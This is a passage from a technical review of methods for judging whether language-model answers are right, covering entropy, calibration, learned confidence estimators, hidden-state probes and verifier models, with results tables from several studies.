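Entropy can also predict errors when a model answers without writing any reasoning. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, asked four models the questions in MMLU-Pro and measured the entropy of the token that gave the chosen option. The table shows how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, as an AUROC:

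| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| All questions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

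Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy mainly detects missing knowledge and works less well when a question requires reasoning. The contrast between biology and mathematics and the lower AUROC on questions with many reasoning steps both fit this conclusion. But history and law depend heavily on knowledge too, and entropy did badly on both. The number of steps changed the AUROC by only 0.05 to 0.10, while the choice of model changed the overall AUROC by up to 0.25. The step counts are also uncertain, because another language model estimated them.

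In six Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the entropies of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in the small models and separated more clearly in the large ones. Across families, size was a poor guide, since the separation was much worse in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Instruction tuning might explain part of that difference, but the paper describes the Mistral model as instruction-tuned in one place and as a base model in another.

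Qwen 72B had a higher AUROC than Qwen 1.5B, meaning it ranked answers better, but Qwen 1.5B was the best calibrated of the four models. All four were overconfident when their entropy was low, which is when users would be most inclined to trust them.

### Entropy against agreement between samples

Entropy can also track correctness better than a simpler measure of certainty. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini 400 questions about short passages and removed part or all of each passage. The title refers to imputation, a statistical method that fills in missing data several times and uses the differences between the results to measure uncertainty. By analogy, a model's answers should vary more when more of the passage is missing.

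For each question, van Buuren sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 and computed their entropy. He defined confidence as the share of the ten that gave the most common answer, right or wrong. Confidence is therefore a measure of peakedness, like entropy, rather than of P(correct). Accuracy was the share of the ten that were right, which is an estimate of P(correct). The study thus tested how well entropy and confidence could predict P(correct).

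Entropy explained at most 24.3 percent of the variation in accuracy between questions (an R-squared of 0.243). This was with half of the passage left, when confidence explained 18.6 percent. With 10 or 30 percent of the passage left, entropy's lead was smaller, at 3.7 percentage points. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

Entropy can add information because it depends on how many other answers there are. If five of ten samples are "Paris" and five are "Lyon", confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 1 bit. If five are "Paris" and the other five are each a different city, confidence is still 0.5, but entropy is 2.16 bits and the pattern looks more like guessing.

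When all ten samples agree, neither measure can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With no passage, the model gave the same right answer every time to 54 questions that it also answered correctly with the full passage. On 41 others, it was right with the full passage but consistently wrong without it. Entropy was close to zero in both groups, even though 43 percent of these 95 consistent answers were wrong.

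Some of those errors come from questions that are ambiguous without their passages. "What does AFC stand for?" came with a passage about American football, and the expected answer was "American Football Conference". Without the passage, the model kept answering "Asian Football Confederation", which is also reasonable. Its low entropy reflects how strongly it favoured that reading of the question.

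### Token entropy and answer entropy

A model can have almost no entropy at each token and still give different answers when asked the same question again. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports this in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set. In one example, a model answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an answer entropy of 1.92 bits.

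These two figures cannot describe the same distribution. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of its token entropies, averaged over the responses the model could write. The answer is part of the response, so its entropy cannot exceed the entropy of the whole response. Mudgal says such responses were often two to five tokens long and each token had a probability above 0.999. Five samples from such a distribution would almost always be identical. The prompt, the settings or the part of the response that Mudgal measured must have differed between the two tests.

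Measured entropy can still be low when a model is uncertain, for two reasons. First, averaging can hide a single uncertain choice in a long response. One bit of entropy averaged over 128 tokens is only 0.008 bits per token, which is below Mudgal's threshold. Second, entropy measured at the final word can miss the uncertainty if the earlier text has already settled the answer, as can happen when a model reasons first. Sampling whole responses would still reveal the model's uncertainty.

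A model can also have low answer entropy and still be wrong. In Mudgal's study, Gemma 3 1B had near-zero answer entropy on all five question sets but was right only 40 to 65 percent of the time. Mudgal also sent high-entropy questions to a larger model, which raised accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points for one small model. This is weak evidence that entropy tracks correctness, because sending the same number of random questions to the larger model might also have raised accuracy. Each test used only 20 to 50 questions.

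### When several answers are valid

High entropy can also mislead, because a model may know many good answers. That is why Kadavath and colleagues concluded in 2022, from their programming tasks, that entropy was not a robust measure of what a model knows. But they computed entropy over the exact text, so two programs that differed only in a variable name counted as different answers.

Later work has largely dealt with that part of the problem. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) groups programs by what they do and computes the entropy over the groups. If ten differently written programs all sort a list correctly, the entropy over their text is 3.32 bits, but their functional entropy is zero. A language model judges whether two programs would always produce the same output. When it called two programs equivalent, tests that ran the code agreed 93 to 97 percent of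 the time.

On 1,055 Python problems, functional entropy predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 across five GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models. The lowest token probability in the program, which needs no extra samples, had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.78. The check that semantic entropy normally uses to group answers by meaning failed on code. It could not tell programs apart, which is the opposite of the problem with exact matching, so it put most of them in one group and the entropy was low whether or not they worked.

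Grouping does not help when the valid answers really are different. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, one had several, and one was too vague to answer without clarification. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers.

The table shows the prediction rejection ratio averaged over five models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one:

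| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with vague questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All sixteen measures in the study did worse, on average, when questions had several right answers or when some of the questions were vague. Having several right answers raised the entropy of correct responses, which made them look like errors. When a question was vague, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation, so these errors had lower entropy than ordinary wrong answers and looked more like correct ones.

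### What makes entropy informative

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that ordinary training can make entropy informative. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the size of the largest group with how often that group's answer was correct. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including models with under 1 billion parameters.

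Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss, which is the average surprisal of real text. If a model gives its most likely answer 70 percent of the time but is right only 60 percent of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss. Training should therefore remove the error, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. It usually can for simple factual questions, but often can't for problems that require written reasoning.

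If a model is calibrated in this way, its error rate is at most half its average entropy in bits, so low average entropy implies a low error rate. This guarantee applies only to questions like those used to check the calibration.

Reasoning and later training often disrupted calibration. Instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version finetuned on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on people's preferences between responses made calibration much worse. Base models that reasoned before answering GSM8K questions were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave other answers.

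This is compatible with the finding by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues that instruction tuning strengthens the link between entropy and correctness, because they measured how entropy changes within one piece of reasoning, while calibration compares confidence with accuracy across many questions. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.3 and is right 30 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but raising that probability would move it away from the correct answer on 70 percent of the questions. A tuned model that is right 80 percent of the time and always ends up with a confidence of 0.99 is overconfident, but it moves towards the correct answer much more often.

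Entropy is therefore most informative when a question is clear and has one right answer, or when the researcher can group equivalent answers reliably. The model must also be capable enough that it is usually right when it is certain, and it must tend to be uncertain when it makes mistakes. The measurement must capture uncertainty about the whole answer, including any choices the model made earlier in its reasoning. The prompt must not contain convincing false information. When a picture and a caption disagree, for instance, entropy can help predict which one a model will follow but not which one is true.

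Entropy alone cannot show whether these conditions hold, because a confident wrong answer can have the same low entropy as a confident right one. A researcher needs labelled questions of the kind the model will face to check both the ranking and the error rate at low entropy, and has to repeat the check for each model and subject. In the study by Sychev and colleagues, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.83 for one model on biology and 0.44 for another on physics.

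## Can correctness be estimated when the right answer is unknown?

A system trained on questions with known answers can estimate whether a model is right about a new question whose answer is unknown, and several such systems do this better than entropy does. They detect confident errors less reliably than other errors, and they become less reliable overall when the new questions differ from the training questions.

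### ConfidNet

The idea of estimating P(correct) itself comes from Corbière and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers. Their ConfidNet is a small network attached to a classifier that has already finished training. It takes the features that the classifier extracts from an image, passes them through five layers and outputs a number ĉ between 0 and 1. The training images have labels, so the researchers can compute P(correct) for each one, and ConfidNet learns to match it by minimising the average squared error:

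L = (1/N) Σ (ĉ(xᵢ) − P(correct)ᵢ)²

The classifier's own weights stay fixed, so its answers don't change.

ConfidNet is trained to minimise squared error, so it predicts the average P(correct) across images it cannot distinguish. Suppose a classifier gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 on a group of such images, each with two options, and is right on 80 percent of them. P(correct) is 0.9 when the classifier is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, so the best single output is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The true P(correct) would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but ConfidNet gives them all the same score. It can detect an error only if the misclassified image's features differ from those of images the classifier gets right.

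The gains over the top probability were modest. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, on a scale of 0 to 100. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the system flags.

| Images | Precision-recall, top probability | Precision-recall, ConfidNet | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
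| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.7 | 57.4 | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.2 | 50.7 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 45.4 | 49.9 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 72.0 | 73.7 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| CamVid (road scenes, by pixel) | 48.5 | 50.5 | 0.844 | 0.850 |

The simplest classifier, in the MNIST row, had by far the largest gain. AUROC rose by less than 0.01 everywhere.

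One difficulty is that a classifier makes few errors on its own training images, so ConfidNet trains on few cases with a low P(correct). The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6 percent of its training images but only 66.0 percent of new images. If it had made no training errors, nearly every target would have been close to 1, and ConfidNet could have done well by always outputting 1.

Training ConfidNet on held-out images helped very little. When Corbière and colleagues set aside 10 percent of the training images for this purpose, the precision-recall score on CIFAR-100 rose only from 73.7 to 73.9, and the MNIST score in the table fell from 57 to 33. The held-out set has a higher error rate but far fewer images. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so at the accuracies above there would be about 2,000 errors among the 45,000 that remain and 1,700 among the 5,000 set aside. Holding out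 more images would provide more errors but leave fewer images to train the classifier.

The shortage of errors may also explain why P(correct) was a better target than a right-or-wrong label (49.9 versus 48.0 on CIFAR-10). A right answer with a P(correct) of 0.55 is nearly an error, but it gets the same label as any other right answer.

A later version, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), uses ĉ to decide when to reject an answer. The system answers if ĉ reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise passes the image to a person or a backup system.

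### Truth Anchoring

Language models rarely choose from a fixed list of classes, so most methods for them estimate the probability that a whole answer is right. Truth Anchoring, a method by Srey and colleagues, starts from an existing score, such as entropy. It computes the score for answers already marked right or wrong, then trains a small network to convert the score into a probability that the answer is right. If answers with an entropy of about 0.2 bits are right 70 percent of the time, the network should learn to convert 0.2 into 0.70. The main training loss is the surprisal of the right-or-wrong labels, and a second term favors ranking right answers above wrong ones.

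These are some of the results for entropy:

| Model and questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-8B, PopQA | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SciQ | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-3-4B, SciQ | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
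| Qwen-3-4B, PopQA | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Calibration improved in every row, often greatly, but AUROC hardly changed in the first five. If the network always assigns a higher probability to an answer with lower entropy, the ranking of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

The last row shows the case where entropy ranked answers worse than chance. The network learned from the labels to reverse the score, though it did slightly worse than a simple reversal would have (0.66). Some other gains required more than a reversal. For semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.43 to 0.69, while a reversal would have given 0.57. The network may have learned, for example, that answers with mid-range scores were the most reliable.

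A wrong answer can still have high confidence after Truth Anchoring corrects the score. One model answered Charles Dickens instead of Anthony Trollope when asked which novelist and Post Office surveyor helped to introduce the pillar box. Truth Anchoring lowered the answer's confidence from 0.877 to 0.591. It also raised the confidence of "Lord Alan Sugar", a correct answer to another question, from 0.172 to 0.271, but the wrong answer's confidence was still more than twice as high.

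A score that is the same for every answer can be perfectly calibrated, so calibration can improve even when a score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half of the training labels on SciQ, the calibration error averaged over ten scores for Ministral-3-8B still fell by 0.22, compared with 0.27 with clean labels, but AUROC fell to about 0.50. This is expected if corrupting a label means reversing it, because reversing half of the labels leaves them with no information about correctness. A large fall in calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a score has become better at finding errors.

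Too few labels can be worse than none. With eight labelled answers from PopQA, the average AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.26, so the network must often have learned the relationship backwards. With 128 labels, the average AUROC was slightly above its original value.

The network usually needs more information than one score to rank answers better. Srey and colleagues found that combining two scores could raise AUROC noticeably, especially when the scores came from different sources, such as the model's activations and its stated confidence. An earlier method called CUE, which adds features from a text encoder, raised AUROC by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.04 for Truth Anchoring, but reduced calibration error less, by 0.14 compared with 0.22.

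### Asking the model, or rewording the question

P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, requires no labels and can work where entropy fails. On PopQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen-3-4B, the model whose entropy ranked answers worse than chance, but on SciQ it scored only 0.51 for the same model. Stated confidence was just as uneven, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA and 0.48 for Gemma-2-9B on the same questions. One reason for caution is that a model's false belief can affect both its answer and its assessment of that answer.

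A second way to estimate correctness without labels is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested this on 7,731 facts with sixteen older models of up to 7 billion parameters. They worded each fact in five ways, had the model choose among candidate answers each time, and averaged its confidence in an answer across the five wordings, counting zero whenever it chose a different one. If the model answers "Kenya" for four wordings, each with a confidence of 0.9, and "Uganda" for the fifth, its average confidence in Kenya is 4 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.72.

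For OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, this reduced the calibration error from 0.154 to 0.029. A variant that reports the least confident of the five answers reduced it slightly further, to 0.024. But if the confidence in Uganda was 0.5, this variant would report Uganda with a confidence of 0.10, even though four of the five wordings favoured Kenya. Its calibration is good partly because it gives low confidence to answers that are probably wrong. Both versions require about five times as much computation as asking once. They also reverse the usual robustness question by using stability under rewording to estimate whether an answer is right.

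### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states, the activations inside the network, to predict whether an answer is right. Tan and colleagues take the activations at the last token, choose the layer that works best on validation questions, and train a three-layer network on labelled answers.

Cho and colleagues found that an even simpler method works about as well. They average the activations of right answers and wrong answers separately, then check which average a new answer is closer to. With GPT-2 on TruthfulQA, this method reached an AUROC of 0.69 using 25 labelled examples and 0.76 using 100.

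On these misconception questions, trained probes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 across four models, while P(True) and the two kinds of entropy never exceeded 0.64. On three conventional question sets, the distance to the two averages had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Qwen2-7B, about the same as P(True). Hidden states therefore seem most useful when a model confidently repeats a common misconception, although their advantage may be smaller on answers the model writes itself.

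The main weakness of probes is that they can fail when the subject or format of the questions changes. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. On HaluEval, which supplies a passage with each question, it scored 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The activations therefore contain the information, but the direction that separates right from wrong answers in HaluEval was almost perpendicular to the one in TruthfulQA. Without labels for the new questions, a user could not tell that the probe was ranking wrong answers above right ones.

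Training on several question sets at once solved much of this problem. When Cho and colleagues trained on three sets and tested on another, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.39 to 0.81. The three GPT-2 models barely improved. They were smaller than the others and not instruction-tuned, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

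A probe may also learn which questions are hard instead of which answers are true. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this early in a model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Once the comparison accounted for question difficulty, hidden states added little information about correctness across different questions. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

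Probes are better than entropy for some purposes and worse for others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes to identify questions for which none of a model's six answers was right. The probe's AUROC was higher than that of first-token entropy by 0.15 in a Llama model and 0.11 in a Gemma model, but the two were equal in a Qwen model. Entropy was better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones (0.69 to 0.87, against 0.59 to 0.71 for the probes), as expected, because it measures confidence directly.

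The same study altered the models' activations to make them decline more questions. The models began to decline questions they had confidently answered wrong only when the alteration was strong enough to make them also decline questions they had answered correctly. This suggests that a confident error can resemble a right answer inside the model as well as in its output.

### A second model as verifier

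Tan and colleagues therefore added a second model. Only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors recurred in Llama 3.1 70B, and when the second model doesn't share an error, its hidden states may show that the answer is wrong.

Their cross-model probe gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trains another probe on the verifier's activations. It then combines the two scores:

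score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

Tan and colleagues chose λ, a number from 0 to 1, using validation questions. The table averages AUROC over four models and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA. For the last column, they trained the probe on one set and tested it on the other.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, new question set |
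|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | No training |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 | No training |
| Probe on the first model | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Both probes lost some accuracy on self-consistent errors, but far less than semantic entropy did. The verifier also reduced the accuracy lost when the question set changed. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because each probe was trained on the same kind of error it was tested on, whereas in practice the training errors would be a mixture.

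There are two possible reasons for the improvement. A verifier from another family may make different mistakes, or a larger verifier may simply know more. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

| Verifier | Verifier alone | Both models | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
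| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

On their own, the two small verifiers were no better than the original probe, but combining either one with the probe improved the result, and the one from a different family helped more. This supports the first explanation. With the large verifiers, the verifier alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the best λ for Qwen2.5-72B gave the first model no weight. Greater knowledge seems to matter more in those cases, which raises the question of whether the larger model should answer in the first place.

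### Labels, access and cost

The methods differ in what a user must have before applying them.

| Method | Labelled answers | Access | Extra cost per answer | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | None | Token probabilities | One short run | Results vary from chance to 0.95 |
| Five rewordings | None | Token probabilities | Four more runs | No retraining |
| Truth Anchoring | Around 100 for a safe ranking | Whatever the original score requires | Almost none | Average fall in calibration error shrinks from 0.22 to 0.14 |
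| ConfidNet | The classifier's training set | Internal features | A small network | Needs further training |
| Hidden-state probe | From about 25 | Activations | Almost none | Can fall to chance or below |
| Cross-model probe | As for a probe | Activations of both models | One reading by the verifier | Loses less than a single probe |

Commercial models typically return only text, so users can't run a probe on their activations. They can instead use an open model as a verifier, giving it the question and the answer and probing its activations. In Tan and colleagues' test, the large verifiers did well without any score from the first model. This method also takes only one pass through the verifier, while methods that compare sampled answers from two models require 10 to 20 more answers per question.

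With a few dozen labelled answers and access to the activations, a probe is probably the best choice for questions of the same kind. Without labels, P(True) is easy to try, but a user can't tell whether it works on a particular kind of question without checking some answers. Truth Anchoring is useful when a system needs an actual probability, for instance to weigh the harm of an error against the effort of asking a person. If the goal is only to decide which answers to check first, the original score usually works just as well.

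### Do these estimates predict robustness?

Nearly all of this work predicts whether an answer is currently right, while Zhao and colleagues predicted whether a model would be right after its prompt changed. An estimate of present correctness can also partly predict later correctness. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a label for initial correctness predicted later correctness with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe with no information about stability would still reach 0.72 if it ranked initially right answers above initially wrong ones 80 percent of the time and was otherwise random. It would correctly order 1,701 × 0.8 + 21 × 0.2 of the pairs that differ in initial correctness and half of the other 522, for a total of 1,626 out of 2,244.

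Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested whether hidden states predict sensitivity to irrelevant details. They wrote sets of four physics problems that were identical except for one irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas. But the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower for the largest area than for the smallest, a 2.8-fold drop in probability.

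Mishra and colleagues called a set sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 nats. For Qwen, half of the 140 sets were sensitive. On 135 of the 140, a probe trained to predict sensitivity had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only entropy and 0.766 for a probe trained to predict correctness. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the sensitivity probe and the entropy classifier ran from −0.07 to 0.14, so it is unclear which was better. The sensitivity probe averaged the hidden states from all four versions of a problem, but a probe that used only one version did nearly as well (0.747).

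The correctness probe's result suggests that much of what these scores predict is difficulty. After Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness explained, its AUROC was still 0.738, which is some evidence that it also detects something else. It's less clear that the probe would work on new material. When they held out whole areas of physics, the result (0.750) did not differ significantly from that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

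This definition of sensitivity also gives entropy a built-in advantage, because the same change in odds is more likely to count as sensitivity when the answer is less certain. Suppose an irrelevant detail divides the odds of the right answer by 2.72. If the answer's probability was 0.50, it falls to 0.27, a drop of 0.62 nats, which counts as sensitive. If it was 0.99, it falls only to 0.973, a drop of 0.02 nats, which is below the threshold.

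*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested whether answers to questions about medical images changed when the researchers added the option "none of the above". In every model, answers that switched between right and wrong had been more uncertain beforehand than those that did not. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, right answers that later became wrong had much higher semantic entropy than the average right answer. Because this comparison includes only answers that were initially right, the difference can't come from detecting initial errors. Entropy can therefore give some indication of robustness without an answer key, at least when the change adds no false information. The difference was smaller when the researchers also removed the correct option, which made "none of the above" the right answer.

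*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to find out whether methods that examine a model's internals can distinguish robust from brittle reasoning in olympiad mathematics. The labels cover only problems that a model always solves in their original form. A solution counts as robust if no type of rewrite of the problem lowers the model's accuracy by more than 0.10, and as fragile if at least one lowers it by 0.25 or more.

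In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe a competition entry that used a probe trained without robustness labels. They trained it on 497 other problems to predict how long a model would reason, as a measure of difficulty, and then classified the easier problems as robust. This method was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for problem length and 18 for one fixed verdict per model. But they had chosen the rule that easier means more robust after looking at the same 34 cases. On the competition's hidden cases, the probe did only slightly better than fixed verdicts, with 10 correct against 9 out of 14 on one track and 14 against 12 out of 21 on the other.

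The rule then failed on a different set of problems. For 137 problems from the MATH benchmark, the probe's AUROC was 0.35, meaning that harder problems tended to be more robust. The rewrites may explain this, because the type that caused most failures on MATH had been applied to 88 percent of the easiest problems but only 45 percent of the hardest, giving the easy ones more chances to fail. In the olympiad set, the most damaging rewrite added a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the correct response was that no solution exists. A model that kept its original answer would count as fragile there but as robust in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A predictor of robustness may therefore work for one kind of change and fail for another.

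None of these three studies showed models a false caption or document after they had answered correctly, so it remains unknown whether a learned estimate would predict which correct answers a model keeps when shown one. Xu and colleagues' neighbour questions do predict this, but using them requires knowing the correct answer to every neighbour question. A probe could estimate whether the model's answer to each of these questions is correct, so the system would not need an answer key when in use.
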